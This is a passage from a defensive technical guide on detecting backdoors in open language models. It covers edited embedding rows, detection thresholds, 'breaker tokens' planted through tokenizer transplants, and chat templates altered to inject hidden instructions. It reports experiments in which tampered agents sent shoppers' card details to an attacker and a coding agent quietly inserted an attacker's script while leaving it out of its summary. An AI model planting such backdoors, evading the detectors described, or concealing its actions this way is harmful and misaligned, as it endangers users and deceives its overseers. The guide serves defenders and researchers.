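| now | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63, 0.54 | 0.092 | 10% | 1 |
| w | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.447 | 141% | 0 |

The change to the row for "no" is the kind that fine-tuning makes. The row for "now" became shorter but kept its direction, and the cosine doesn't measure a change in length. The row for "w" is as long as before but points in a completely different direction, as it would after an edit like Yang and colleagues'.

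Step 2 can also reveal an edit to the tokenizer. If someone has swapped two token IDs but left the table unchanged, matching rows by token string shows two large differences, while matching them by ID shows none.

#### Why one number for the whole table is useless

It is tempting to compare the two tables with a single figure. Llama 3's table has 128,256 rows. Suppose each has length r. The length of the whole table, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, is then

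r × √128,256 ≈ 358r.

An attacker now replaces one row with an unrelated vector of the same length. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are usually close to perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the new row differs from the old one by

√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r.

The whole table has therefore moved by 1.41r ÷ 358r ≈ 0.0039, or about 0.4% of its length. If the defender treats each table as one long list of numbers, the cosine between them is about 0.99999. The average difference per row is even less informative, at roughly 0.001% of a row's length. But the replaced row has changed by 141% of its length, and its cosine with the original row is about 0.

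Real rows vary in length and often share a common direction, so the exact figures will differ, but changing one row among 128,256 will still have little effect on an overall score. The defender therefore has to look at the largest change in any row.

### Rows that move for ordinary reasons

#### Quantisation

Quantisation changes every row a little, by an amount that depends on the method. One simple method stores weights in blocks of 32 with one scale per block. If the weights follow a bell curve, rounding them this way to eight bits changes each row by an estimated 0.5% of its length, and rounding to four bits changes it by about 9%.

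Eight-bit rounding changes the table as a whole by 0.5%, more than the 0.4% change from replacing a row. Comparing individual rows makes the two easy to tell apart. Even after four-bit rounding, an untampered row has a cosine of about 0.996 with the original, while the replaced row's cosine is near 0.

But coarse rounding can hide a subtler edit. If an attacker changes a row by only 5% before quantising it to four bits, the change is smaller than the rounding error. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), which presents a method for cleaning backdoored models, acknowledges that attacks with small weight changes are hard to detect. It is still unknown how small a single-row edit can be and still work reliably in a large model.

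As with the tokenizer, converting the golden reference as a control often avoids the problem. If the conversion uses the same quantisation settings as the distributed model, the two tables should normally match exactly, and any row that differs needs an explanation.

#### Fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, a row of the embedding table gets a training signal only when its token appears in the input. This happens in almost every batch for "the" but may never happen for a rare token like "cf". Kurita and colleagues relied on this, expecting the victim's fine-tuning to leave their trigger rows almost untouched. It also helps the defender, because if a rare token's row has moved a long way, the fine-tuning data probably contained that token unusually often, or someone edited the row directly.

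Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step, can shorten a row even if its token never appears in the training data. The effect is small and doesn't change the row's direction. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, 10,000 steps shorten a row by about 0.2%.

When a model reuses its embedding table as the output head, every row affects the model's predictions at every training step, even the rows of tokens that never occur, as Land and Bartolo explain. Training pushes the rows of those unused tokens in a similar direction, so that the model learns not to pick them. The push is weak, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales up weak, steady signals, so a rare token's row may still move some distance. The defender should therefore compare its movement with that of other rare tokens' rows. If hundreds of them moved together and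 one moved differently, that one deserves attention.

Many fine-tuners don't train the embedding table. Instead, they train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to other parts of the model. If the documentation says the table was frozen, every row should be identical to the base model's, so the defender needs no statistical threshold.

#### Resized vocabularies

If a fine-tuner adds tokens, the new rows have no counterparts in the base table. Software usually fills them with random numbers or values close to the average row, and training then changes them. The new rows can look unusual as a group even without tampering. Land and Bartolo found that the added tokens formed a separate cluster in Rakuten 7B, a model with an extended Japanese vocabulary.

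The defender still needs to compare the old rows with the base, even if the table has a large cluster of new ones. The new rows can only go through the weaker checks for tables without a trusted copy. An attacker can design a token's row to pass those checks before someone transplants it into another model.

Padding rows have no strings, so the defender matches them by position. Ordinary text can't reach a changed padding row unless the tokenizer also has an entry for it.

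### Setting a threshold

#### Dividing by word frequency

*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) presents E-PUR, a detector that compares embedding rows. It measures how far each embedding row of a fine-tuned BERT has moved from the original and divides that distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency in ordinary text, treating any frequency below 20 as 20.

Suppose two rows have both moved by 0.9. One belongs to a word that occurs a million times in the reference text. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the row's score is 0.9 ÷ 13.8 ≈ 0.07. The other row belongs to a word that occurs 20 times, so its score is 0.9 ÷ 3.0 = 0.30, more than four times as high.

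In the published example, the trigger scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 would have separated the trigger from the other words, but Zhang and colleagues don't offer a universal cut-off. They restore the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values, reasoning that losing some fine-tuning in 200 rows does little harm.

They combined row restoration with a second defence, which mixes the suspect model's other weights with the original ones and fine-tunes the result. Against Yang and colleagues' single-row attack, the second defence alone reduced attack success from 100% to 44.63%, and using both reduced it to 14.25%. Some of the remaining successes are ordinary errors, since the clean SST-2 model in Yang and colleagues' experiments already gave the attacker's label to about 9% of triggered sentences.

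Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and penalised the length of the trigger's row during training. After both defences, this attack succeeded 21.85% of the time on one task and 32.48% on another, compared with 14.19% and 21.77% for a plain trigger-word attack. The defences still worked fairly well, but these figures don't show whether E-PUR found the row or the other defence stopped most of the attacks.

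The evidence comes from BERT classifiers, which do not use the embedding table as an output head. In a chat model that does, the rows for rare tokens change for the reasons above, so the defender can't assume that the same scores would separate triggers from ordinary words.

#### Comparing with clean relatives

A frequency list only approximates how far a row should move. The defender can estimate this more directly by measuring how far the same row moved in other fine-tunes of the same base model that they have reason to trust.

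Khilar used this approach on a different part of the model, the matrices that read each token in the early layers. He first ranked tokens by how strongly a fine-tune's changes acted on them. The rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what he was measuring came from the base model. He then measured how many standard deviations each token's score was above its average across about five clean fine-tunes. The highest-ranked token in the vocabulary was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors he tested on two small models.

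Applied to an embedding table, the procedure would look like this:

1. Find about five fine-tunes of the same base from sources the defender trusts. They should have trained the embedding table, because frozen tables show no movement to learn from.
2. Measure how far each row moved from the base in each of these models.
3. Divide each model's movements by that model's median, so that a longer or faster training run doesn't make every row look suspicious.
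4. For each token, compute the average and standard deviation across the clean models.
5. Scale the suspect model in the same way, express each row's movement in standard deviations above the clean average, and sort.

Khilar tested a similar rescaling on six clean models that had been trained with a different recipe. It reduced the number of false alarms from two to zero, and his method still detected every backdoor. Nobody appears to have published the same test on embedding rows, so the benefit there is inferred from his results.

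Five models are enough to rank rows by how suspicious they look, but too few to determine which rows were tampered with. A standard deviation estimated from five values is sometimes far too small by chance. Even if no row has been tampered with and the movements follow a bell curve, about 0.04% of rows would land more than ten estimated standard deviations above their average. That is about 50 false alarms in a table of 128,256 rows. Pooling tokens of similar frequency gives a steadier estimate of the normal spread. The defender can then run the procedure on a sixth clean model and set the threshold above its highest score.

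A row whose change from the base model exceeds the threshold may have been tampered with. If its token is a product name in a model tuned for that product, heavy training may explain the change. If the token is an obscure string that the model's stated purpose doesn't explain, the defender can restore the row from the base model and see whether the model's behaviour changes on sentences containing that token.

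#### What a low score means

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) suggests that backdoors from ordinary poisoned fine-tuning can be easy to detect by scanning the embedding layer and easy to erase by fine-tuning. Other results give reason to doubt both claims. Khilar's backdoored models had frozen embedding tables, so a row comparison would have found no difference for any token, even though the trigger worked almost every time. Yang and colleagues' edited rows survived fine-tuning.

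Attackers can also train against the detector. When Khilar added his own detection statistic to the attacker's training objective as a penalty, his method found none of the triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time with no loss of clean accuracy. An attacker could also penalise how far an embedding row moves. A backdoor that depends on a single row would probably be harder to hide, since that row has to change for the attack to work, but an attacker could spread the change over several tokens.

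Restoring the original row completely removes an attack that changed only that row, but restoring rows does not always work. When Khilar restored every weight his method had scanned, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, because those weights carried traces of the trigger but did not make it work.

### Without a trusted copy

An embedding table can be partly checked without a reference, because tokens with similar uses tend to have similar rows, and a row's length can reflect how often its token appeared in training. Land and Bartolo tested the second relationship thoroughly, but to find badly trained tokens rather than tampering. The neighbour and output-head checks below are inferred from how embedding tables work, and no published study appears to have measured how well they detect an edited row.

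#### Row lengths

The simplest check is to sort the rows by length and read the tokens at both ends, which could reveal a careless edit. It could also reveal a row made by averaging others, as in embedding surgery, because such a row may be shorter than normal. The average of ten unrelated rows of equal length is about 32% as long as each row. Words of praise are related, so their average would be longer than that, but probably still shorter than a normal row.

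Yang and colleagues' rescaling defeats this check completely. It also produces many false alarms, because genuine rows vary in length.

Published results on inspecting weights without a reference are mixed. Tanveer's scanner, which also runs the model, labelled four of five backdoored models "BACKDOORED". It labelled the fifth "SUSPICIOUS", along with all 17 clean ones, so rejecting every suspicious model would have meant rejecting every model tested. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports that an AI agent that could read the weights of vision-language models but not run them flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. The agent looked for groups of unusual weights in a few layers whose neighbours were smooth, and for several other signs of that particular attack. It would have far less to find if only a single row had been rescaled.

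#### Nearest neighbours

The defender can list a token's nearest neighbours, the tokens whose rows have the highest cosine similarity to its own. In a typical table, the neighbours of "happy" include the same word with a capital letter or a leading space, along with words of similar meaning. After embedding surgery, the neighbours of "cf" should include some of the ten words of praise whose rows were averaged to make its new row, which would be hard to explain for a two-letter string.

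A row optimised by gradient descent need not resemble any word. It may have no close neighbours, or it may be much further than usual from its own capitalised form. The defender can search for such distant variants automatically by pairing tokens that differ only in capitals or a leading space and listing the pairs with the lowest cosine similarity.

For a table of 128,256 rows with 4,096 numbers each, comparing every row with every other takes about 67 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can finish in under a minute. Reading the results takes longer. Rare names, fragments of words and badly trained tokens often have strange neighbours in untampered models, so strange neighbours are only a reason to look more closely.

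#### Disagreement with the output head

If the model has a separate output head, it has two rows for each token, one in the embedding table and one in the output head. An attacker who edits only the embedding table leaves the output head's row intact. The defender can list each token's neighbours in both tables and look for tokens whose two lists have nothing in common. If "cf" is close to "great" in the embedding table but to other short abbreviations in the output head, its embedding row is suspect.

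Directly comparing a token's rows in the input and output embedding tables can mislead, because the tables may represent the same meaning in different ways. An attacker may also evade a check between the tables by editing both. The check is impossible in models that use one table for input and output.

#### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary almost never occur in its training data, usually because the developer built the tokenizer from different text. Land and Bartolo call these tokens under-trained and describe two ways to find them.

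In a model with a separate output head, the length of a token's embedding row can indicate whether the token appeared in training. A token that never appears gets no training signal, so weight decay shrinks its row towards zero, or the row stays at its small starting value. In a model with a shared table, the check averages the rows of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as numbered placeholders. It then computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between this average and every other row. A small distance suggests that a token is also unused, because training pushes the rows of all unused tokens in the same direction.

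Either method ranks the tokens. Land and Bartolo took the top 2% and tested each token by prompting the model to repeat it. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. For Llama 3 8B, 556 of the 2,540 candidates met this standard. They also compared the indicators with actual token counts in OLMo v1.7's public training data, and found that the two were correlated across the whole range of frequencies.

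Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, so finding one is not evidence of tampering. But these tokens are attractive triggers because users rarely type them, and a defender could reasonably inspect them first.

The indicators can also be inconsistent. A token's row in the output head may lie close to the average of the unused tokens while its embedding row is as long as that of a common word. Either the token appeared often in the training input but was never a prediction target, or someone has replaced the embedding row. The first explanation fits start-of-text markers, such as the one in AI21's Jamba, which was clearly part of training but which the model almost never produces. That explanation is less likely to apply to an ordinary string with the same pattern.

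An attacker can avoid the inconsistency by keeping the new row as short as the old one. The trigger may still work, because many current models rescale a vector before the first layer, which gives a short vector more effect than its length suggests. With a trusted copy, the cosine between the old and new rows would reveal the change in direction even though the norm of their difference is tiny.

The length indicator also depends on how the developer trained the model. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to rely on its output head. Pythia's training applied decay only to the weights used in each step, so the models' unused rows are short but not close to zero.

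### Soft prompts and other small files of vectors

A soft prompt's vectors have no token strings, so the defender can't match them to rows in a trusted table. If the publisher provides a hash or signature for the soft prompt, checking it is the best option.

Otherwise, the defender can first check that the file contains only the declared number of vectors, each as wide as the base model's rows, then compare their lengths with those of ordinary rows and list the nearest tokens to each one. These checks can't show that a soft prompt is safe. A vector that almost matches the row for a particular word gives some idea of the input the model will receive, but training a soft prompt doesn't require its vectors to resemble any word, so a legitimate vector may have no meaningful neighbours.

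The closest published detector is for LoRA adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, without running them. The detector looks for patterns in the matrices that an adapter adds to a model's attention layers, and a soft prompt has no such matrices. According to Khilar, detectors of this kind must be trained on a labelled collection of clean and poisoned adapters. No comparable collection of soft prompts appears to exist.

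Files that supply rows for named tokens are easier to check. The defender should attach the file to a clean copy of the base model, save the resulting embedding table, and compare it with the original. Only the rows for the new tokens should differ. Some adapter files can contain a complete replacement embedding table, so they need the same check, even if their descriptions mention only a change of style or a new skill.

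## Tokens that become harmful when moved to another model

The checks on embedding rows so far examine a token in the model that contains it. But developers sometimes move tokens from one model (the donor) into another (the base), which is called a tokenizer transplant. The receiving model is called the base even if it is already a finished chat model. A new embedding row is computed for each transplanted token, and a token that does nothing in the donor can then disrupt the base.

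### Why developers move tokenizers

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, and it may suit some languages poorly. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project that builds open models for Portuguese, replaced the 151,000-token vocabulary of three Qwen3 models with a 49,000-token Portuguese one, which removed about 68% of the models' embedding parameters.

Other transplants let models work together. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large one checks them, which is simplest if both use the same token IDs. In distillation, a small model learns from the probabilities that a large one gives to each token. Merging combines the weights of several models, so each embedding row has to belong to the same token in all of them. Arcee AI's *mergekit*, an open-source toolkit for merging models, includes a transplant program called mergekit-tokensurgeon, which its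 documentation recommends for speculative decoding and distillation.

### How a transplant computes a new row

The base model has no embedding rows for the new tokens, and learning them through further training takes a lot of compute. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Neto, 2025) presents a method that needs no training. It uses tokens found in both vocabularies, called anchors, as reference points.

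For a token t that only the donor has, the method first approximates the token's donor row as a weighted sum of the anchors' donor rows:

eₜ(donor) ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ eⱼ(donor)

It then applies the same weights to the anchors' rows in the base:

eₜ(new) = Σⱼ αⱼ eⱼ(base)

eⱼ(donor) and eⱼ(base) are the rows of anchor j in the donor and base models, and αⱼ is its weight, which can be negative. Tokens that both models have keep their base rows.

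Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) chooses the anchors. It first picks the anchor most strongly correlated with the token's donor row and subtracts the best multiple of it. It then picks the anchor that best matches the remainder, recalculates all the weights, and repeats until it has a set number of anchors. Goddard and Neto recommend 64 anchors.

Reusing the weights makes sense if rotating one embedding table roughly gives the other. A rotation preserves weighted sums, so weights that rebuild a token in the donor should also rebuild it in the base. Goddard and Neto offer this as a rationale and do not claim to prove that it always holds.

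A drop in quality after a tokenizer transplant is weak evidence of sabotage, because a transplant can damage a model without any tampering. When Goddard and Neto put Llama 3's tokenizer into Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 55.9% to 14.6%. They suspect the cause is how the two tokenizers split numbers, since Llama 3's groups digits in threes and Mistral NeMo's separates them.

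### The same weights, two different rows

Suppose that two anchors have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) in the donor, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base. An attacker adds a token to the donor whose row is the first anchor minus the second, so the weights are 1 and −1. The results are:

- In the donor: 1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 0.1) = (0, −0.1), which has length 0.1.
- In the base: 1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (1, −1), which has length 1.41.

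The donor's anchors point almost the same way and nearly cancel, while the base's anchors are perpendicular and do not.

Suppose both models also use these rows as their output head, and the last internal vector in each is (1, −0.5). In the donor, the planted token scores 0.05, far below the anchors' 1 and 0.95. In the base, it scores 1.5, above the anchors' 1 and −0.5, so the software picks it.

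No rotation could turn the first pair of anchors into the second, so the example violates the method's assumption. Real models satisfy that assumption only approximately, which an attacker can exploit.

This example shows only the effect of reusing weights. A defender could find a donor row of length 0.1 among rows of length 1 by sorting the rows by length. The real construction also controls how the row looks in the donor.

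### Breaker tokens

Liu, Yu and colleagues call this kind of token a breaker token in their 2026 paper *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, later retitled *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*.

In their construction, the attacker chooses the weights to meet two goals. In the base, the weighted sum should match the average of the model's last internal vectors on ordinary text. A token scores highly when its row points the same way as the last internal vector, so a token with this row scores well in almost any context. In the donor, the sum should have almost no component in the directions that the donor's internal vectors mostly use, so the token scores poorly there. The attacker needs public copies of both models but does not train either one.

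Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, a breaker token needs no trigger in the user's text, because the transplant itself activates it. The attacker also chooses what text the reader sees, since the tokenizer can map the token's ID to any string. Liu and colleagues show one model that repeats the token endlessly, one that inserts an insult into a maths solution, and one that adds a tracking tag to an otherwise good answer.

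#### How often the attack worked

Liu and colleagues tested 65 pairs of models with OMP. They gave each model 256 prompts from each of three pools (general instructions, reading questions and school maths) and counted the replies that contained the planted token. Each rate below is the highest among the three pools.

| Pairs | Number | Replies with the token, base after transplant | Replies with the token, donor |
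|---|---|---|---|
| Small models only | 20 | 53% on average | 0.9% on average |
| Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 6 | 54% on average | 4.3% on average |
| Small bases, large donors | 23 | 93% in the median pair | at most 1% in 12 of the pairs with a base rate of 90% or more |
| Large bases, small donors | 16 | 65% on average | 7.8% on average |

Results varied widely around these averages. In ten of the 20 small pairs, the base produced the token in at least half of its replies on at least one pool, while the donor produced it in at most 5%. In four other pairs, the base produced it in fewer than 2% of replies. An attacker can find out in advance which pairs work, because both models are public.

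Breaker tokens seem unlikely to arise by accident. On two model pairs, Liu and colleagues added a random embedding row of normal length and then an unusually long one, and the base model never produced either token in its replies.

They also used a single Gemma-2-2B checkpoint as the donor for 13 different bases, keeping its original weights and adding a different row for each base. In eight of the bases, the planted token appeared in more than 99% of replies on average. It appeared in at most 3% of the donor's replies on any pool. One file can carry several such rows. A donor with five planted rows affected all five intended targets, although in one of them the planted token that appeared most often was meant for another model.

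Other transplant methods that reuse weights are vulnerable too. Liu and colleagues designed rows for three of them, FOCUS, CLP and WECHSEL, and the best pairs produced the token in 79%, 94% and 71% of replies. Each row was built for the method that moved it, so these results don't show whether a row made for OMP would still work if FOCUS moved it.

#### Would ordinary tests notice?

Some of the most successful attacks also badly damaged the model. When Qwen2-0.5B received tokens from Ministral-3B, every reply to a maths problem contained the planted token. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, was 18 before the transplant, 43 after a clean transplant and 735 with the planted row. Anyone who ran a standard text-prediction test would have rejected that model.

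Liu and colleagues answer this objection with six pairs in which a clean transplant did little harm and the planted token still appeared in over 90% of replies on at least one pool. They conclude that the attack can succeed in a model that remains fit to deploy. However, they selected these pairs using only results from the clean transplant, before the attack. In one of the six, Gemma-3-1B with tokens from Gemma-2-2B, perplexity was 29 originally, 35 after a clean transplant and 50 after the attack. Scores on two multiple-choice tests hardly changed, because such tests usually compare the given answers instead of having the model write freely. A developer who relied on them would have missed the attack, while a text-prediction test would at least have given the developer a reason to investigate.

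### Why inspecting the donor is not enough

Liu and colleagues first tried an outlier score, which measures how much of a row lies outside the donor's main directions. The planted rows had scores in the dense middle of the distribution, so any threshold strict enough to catch them would also reject much of the genuine vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues then ran the Magikarp scanner, which is based on Land and Bartolo's indicators for under-trained tokens. It flags a row if it is among the shortest 1% or closely resembles the rows of unused tokens. The planted rows evaded the resemblance test on all 20 small pairs, but the scanner flagged them as unusually short on five pairs. Liu and colleagues dismiss this as a side effect unrelated to malicious design, but a defender with only a handful of added tokens to review could still use this flag. An attacker can avoid it by also controlling the row's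 length, as Liu and colleagues do for the other three transplant methods.

#### A limit on any single score

Liu and colleagues prove that choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose a defender computes one number for each donor row and rejects rows whose number falls in a forbidden range. After meeting both goals, the attacker can often adjust the row further without changing its effect in either model. If those adjustments change the defender's number, the attacker can make the numbers for planted rows follow the same distribution as those for genuine rows.

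Let m be the share of planted rows that the detector misses, and u the share of genuine rows whose values the attacker can't imitate. The detector must then flag at least

1 − m − u

of the genuine vocabulary. If it misses 10% of planted rows and the attacker can't imitate 5% of genuine ones, it flags at least 85% of genuine tokens. In a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 85,000 false alarms.

The proof covers row length and the outlier score, and it extends to several such measurements at once if the attacker has enough freedom to control them all. It does not cover measurements of the token's effect in the base model, because the attacker can't change that effect without weakening the attack. The defender therefore has a better chance after the transplant, when the new row exists and the defender can run the model with it.

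#### Comparing the donor with its publisher's copy

When the donor is a well-known model, a simpler check is to compare it with a golden reference. An outsider who adds a row to Google's Gemma has to distribute an altered copy, which the comparison would expose. Downloading the donor from its real publisher avoids the altered copy. Neither precaution helps if the attacker published the donor, or if the donor is a fine-tuned model whose new tokens have no trusted counterpart.

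### Fine-tuning and merging leave the row in place

Developers often fine-tune a model after a transplant, but this may not remove the harmful token from its outputs. Liu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) for the attacked Qwen2-0.5B on three datasets. An adapter trained on general instructions cut the share of outputs containing the token to 3% for prompts of that kind, but the share was still 70% on maths problems and 99% when the model continued encyclopedia text. An adapter trained on maths removed the token completely from maths replies but left it in 64% of replies to general instructions.

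In a second attacked model, training on general instructions reduced the rate to 3% on maths as well, but the rate was still 87% on encyclopedia text. A developer who tests only on the kind of data used for fine-tuning could therefore conclude that the token is gone.

These adapters changed the model's attention and feed-forward layers but not its embedding table or output head, so the planted row stayed intact. Larger adapters reduced the rate further on several tasks, but even the largest left it at 88% on encyclopedia text. Liu and colleagues did not test retraining the embedding rows themselves, which would act on the planted row directly.

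Merging with a clean model did no better. Liu and colleagues tried three merging methods on two attacked models, and the token still appeared in at least 99.6% of replies. A rule in Arcee AI's mergekit documentation helps explain this. If only one of the merged models has a token, mergekit uses that model's embedding row for all of them. The merge therefore changes the surrounding weights but has no clean row to combine with the planted one.

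### Quarantining and testing the new rows

The remaining option is to treat every transplanted row as untrusted until it passes a test in the base model. Until then, the software should not be able to output that row's token.

To prevent a model from generating a token, it is safer to have the generation software exclude the token's ID than to replace the token's row with zeros, which mergekit has a setting for. A row of zeros gives the token a score of exactly 0, which is still the highest score if every other token scores below 0.

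#### What quarantine costs

Goddard and Neto's comparisons roughly indicate how much worse a model would perform if every new row stayed in quarantine. Besides their own method, they tried giving all unshared tokens a row of zeros or the average of the base's rows, neither of which uses the donor's vectors. Bits per byte measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Rows for the new tokens | Mistral NeMo with Llama 3's tokenizer: MMLU | Bits per byte | Llama 3 1B with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer: MMLU | Bits per byte |
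|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no transplant | 64.5% | 0.530 | 36.7% | 0.661 |
| OMP with 64 anchors | 62.2% | 0.742 | 36.4% | 0.716 |
| Average row | 59.4% | 0.899 | 36.4% | 0.718 |
| Zeros | 58.5% | 0.988 | 36.4% | 0.717 |

In Llama 3 1B, the substitutes barely reduce performance. The two vocabularies share about 110,000 tokens, which Goddard and Neto note include nearly all the English tokens needed for the tests. Mistral NeMo and Llama 3 share only about 71,000, and performance clearly drops. For a project like Tucano, permanent quarantine could defeat the purpose of the transplant, which is to gain the new Portuguese tokens.

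The harm also depends on what the model is used for. In speculative decoding, the large model checks every token the small one drafts. A breaker token in the small model should therefore mostly waste time, because the large model would reject it.

A defender could also compute the new rows without the donor's vectors. Goddard and Neto describe older methods that split a new token into pieces from the old vocabulary and combine the rows of those pieces. A planted vector would not affect a method that uses only the base model's rows. The result is usually less accurate without further training. Liu and colleagues did not test this approach as a defence.

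#### Testing a row before releasing it

Liu and colleagues propose an audit for developers who have just performed a transplant:

1. Run the same general tests on the model before and after, and look for a jump in perplexity or for replies that repeat themselves.
2. Generate replies to varied prompts and rank tokens by how much more often they appear than before.
3. Give the model an empty or nearly empty prompt. Common words should come first, and a rare token at the top is suspicious.
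4. Change the subject, the wording and the randomness of the sampling, and look for a token that stays among the likeliest choices throughout.

If one token dominates unrelated replies, they recommend discarding the donor's files and starting again with files from a trusted source or with a different transplant method.

The second step should compare the modified base's replies with the donor's replies to the same prompts, because a breaker token is common in the former and almost absent from the latter. The original base is a less useful baseline because it could not produce the new tokens at all, so every new token that appears will seem to have increased.

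The defender does not have to wait for the token to appear. A model calculates a probability for every token at each position in a text, so one pass over a large body of text tests all the new rows together. Liu and colleagues turn this into a limit on how often a token can appear. Let q be a probability threshold, δ the share of positions at which the token's probability reaches q, and T the length of a reply in tokens. The chance that the token appears in a reply is then at most

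1 − (1 − q)ᵀ + δT.

For a reply of 256 tokens, with q and δ both at 0.00001, the limit is about 0.5%. With δ at 1%, the last term alone is 2.56, which puts the limit above 1 and makes it uninformative. The thresholds must therefore be very strict, and confirming such a small δ takes hundreds of thousands of positions.

This guarantee depends on the test text resembling the text the model will handle in use. The published breaker tokens are aimed at the average internal vector, so they appear almost everywhere and are easy to catch this way. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead aim at a direction specific to one task. A token that appears only in medical answers, for example, could pass a test on encyclopedia articles, so the defender should include text from the subjects the model will be used for. The guarantee also covers only what the model writes, so a new row could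 still change the model's behaviour when the token appears in a user's message.

Quarantine followed by testing should stop the strong attacks in the published experiments, since a token that appears in half of all replies would be hard to miss. It is less certain to stop a rare or narrowly targeted token. Liu and colleagues say they have not fully evaluated any of the defences they suggest, so the audit has no measured detection rate.

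#### What other groups have confirmed

Liu and colleagues measured the attack's success rates themselves, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well it works on larger models. Other researchers can repeat the tests because the models and prompts are public and the team released its optimisation code, though not any ready-made malicious tokenizers.

*Tucano 2 Cool* applied OMP, the transplant method, to its three Qwen3 models and reports that they kept substantial performance on its harder benchmarks, with the expected losses on tests that depend more on predicting text. This shows that others find the method useful enough to adopt, but it does not test the attack.

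## Inspecting chat templates and other configuration files

If someone has edited a model's chat template, the model can receive text that neither the user nor the operator wrote, even if its weights, tokenizer and embedding rows are genuine. Researchers first showed this in the laboratory, and in November 2026 a scan of the Hub found criminals doing it.

### How one added condition works

A chat template is a program, so it can contain conditions. For example, a genuine template might add tool descriptions only if the operator has supplied tools.

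Suppose an attacker adds a condition at the top of the chat template that writes the system message "Answer in one word." whenever the latest user message contains the word "refund". A user who asks about opening hours gets a normal reply, but one who asks "How do I get a refund?" gets a single word. The user can't see why, because the chat window shows only the question and the answer.

Fogel and colleagues give the general form. Let T be the publisher's template, m the conversation, τ the trigger and π the attacker's instruction. The tampered template T′ produces

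T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ;

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

The two templates produce identical prompts unless the trigger is present, so no test of the model's behaviour without the trigger can distinguish them. When the trigger is present, the tampered template inserts the attacker's instruction before the operator's system message, where models learn to treat text as authoritative. The edit takes fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds.

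Some older template attacks ran code on the user's machine. According to JFrog, the only publicly known case for GGUF is CVE-2024-34359, which affects versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Updating the library stops that attack, but not a template that only adds a sentence to the prompt, because templates are designed to add text.

### What the edit did to eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using the clean or the tampered template, with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". A real user might well type that phrase. When it appeared, the tampered template instructed the model to give plausible but wrong answers.

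Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In the other combinations, it stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the clean result on average, and the largest shift was 6 points, for GPT-OSS-20B. Without the trigger, the prompt was identical to the clean one, so the template can't have caused a shift. Adding the trigger phrase to a question changes the prompt slightly even under the clean template, which may explain some of the variation.

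The wrong answers were hard to spot. Asked for the capital of Australia, Llama-3.1-8B answered Canberra normally and Sydney when triggered. Larger models mostly followed the hidden instruction more closely. Triggered accuracy was 19.2% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the largest. Qwen3-4B was the most resistant and still answered 67.6% of questions correctly.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. No model did so without the active backdoor. With the backdoor active, an average of 90% of replies included the address when the instruction called for visible text, 81% when it called for an invisible comment, and 67% when it called for an encoded version.

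Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, which are inference engines (programs that load and run a model). Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Each engine runs the template before the model receives any input, so switching engines offers no protection.

#### Models that can act

The consequences are worse when the model controls other software. Fogel and colleagues ran a web-browsing agent on a tampered Qwen3-14B and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The attack was triggered when the words "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared in the agent's context, so nobody had to type anything unusual. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase normally. It sent no data to that server in three trials that never reached the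 checkout.

In another test, a coding agent built a clean web application. When the developer asked the agent to "make it production ready", it also inserted a script from the attacker's server and did not mention this in its summary. These demonstrations used only a few trials. In a larger test on the AgentDojo benchmark, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of episodes with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B.

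Common defences against prompt injection had little effect because they scan user messages, web pages and tool results for instructions, while this attack's instructions arrive as part of the system message. One defence reduced the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36% on a second benchmark, but the agent failed every legitimate task.

### When the model checks for the trigger

*BadTemplate* describes a simpler edit, in which the attacker permanently adds a sentence to the system message, such as an instruction to classify any text containing "cf" as positive. The template contains no conditional logic because the model detects the trigger by following the instruction. The sentence appears in every prompt, so the attack is much easier for a defender to find.

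The experiments covered six open models and five classification tasks, including film reviews, spam and product types. The results below are for a single-word trigger on the strongest and weakest of these models. The clean figures are what the attacker would get by chance, because the test sets contain equal numbers from each class.

| Task | Classes | Clean template | Llama-3.1-70B, tampered | Phi-3.5-mini, tampered |
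|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 99.6% | 47.0% |
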